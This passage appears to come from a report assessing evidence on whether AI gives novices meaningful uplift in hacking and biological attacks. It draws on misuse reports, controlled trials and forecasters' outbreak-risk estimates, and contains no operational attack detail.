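Misuse reports and trials together give their strongest evidence on hacking. In the RAND trial, almost no novices could complete the harder attacks without AI, which provides the baseline that misuse reports lack. A control group adds less when the baseline is close to zero. If an agent can complete the same attack from a simple request, nearly everything a novice achieves with it is uplift over having no AI. The firewall attacker also shows that people with limited skills will use AI to attack real victims.

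This makes it quite likely that AI can now turn a beginner into a dangerous hacker, meaning someone who can break into poorly maintained systems through known flaws. Sperisen and colleagues expected unskilled people to be able to attack many unrepaired systems "very soon, if not now." But a beginner still might not be able to cause severe harm by OpenAI's definition. Nobody in these trials attacked a network that people were actively defending, and defenders can use AI too.

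The evidence in biology is much weaker. Criminal cases suggest that a few people have both some scientific training and the wish to poison others, but the cases don't show how much a chatbot helped. The laboratory trial measured this and found that mid-2025 models helped modestly at most. Late-2026 models are far more capable, but no public trial of that size has tested them with novices in a laboratory, so any claim that they do or don't make such a novice dangerous is an extrapolation.

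Parry and colleagues' forecasters extrapolated this way. After learning the results, they expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Progress may be that slow in laboratory work, which still depends on manual skill and patience. But hacking agents went from giving modest help to solving whole challenges within months, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast models improve on tests.

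The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined a major outbreak as one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the trial's results. It would be 0.7%, they said, if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%. They evidently thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would multiply the danger by much less than five, presumably because a person also needs materials, a place to work and a reason to do it.
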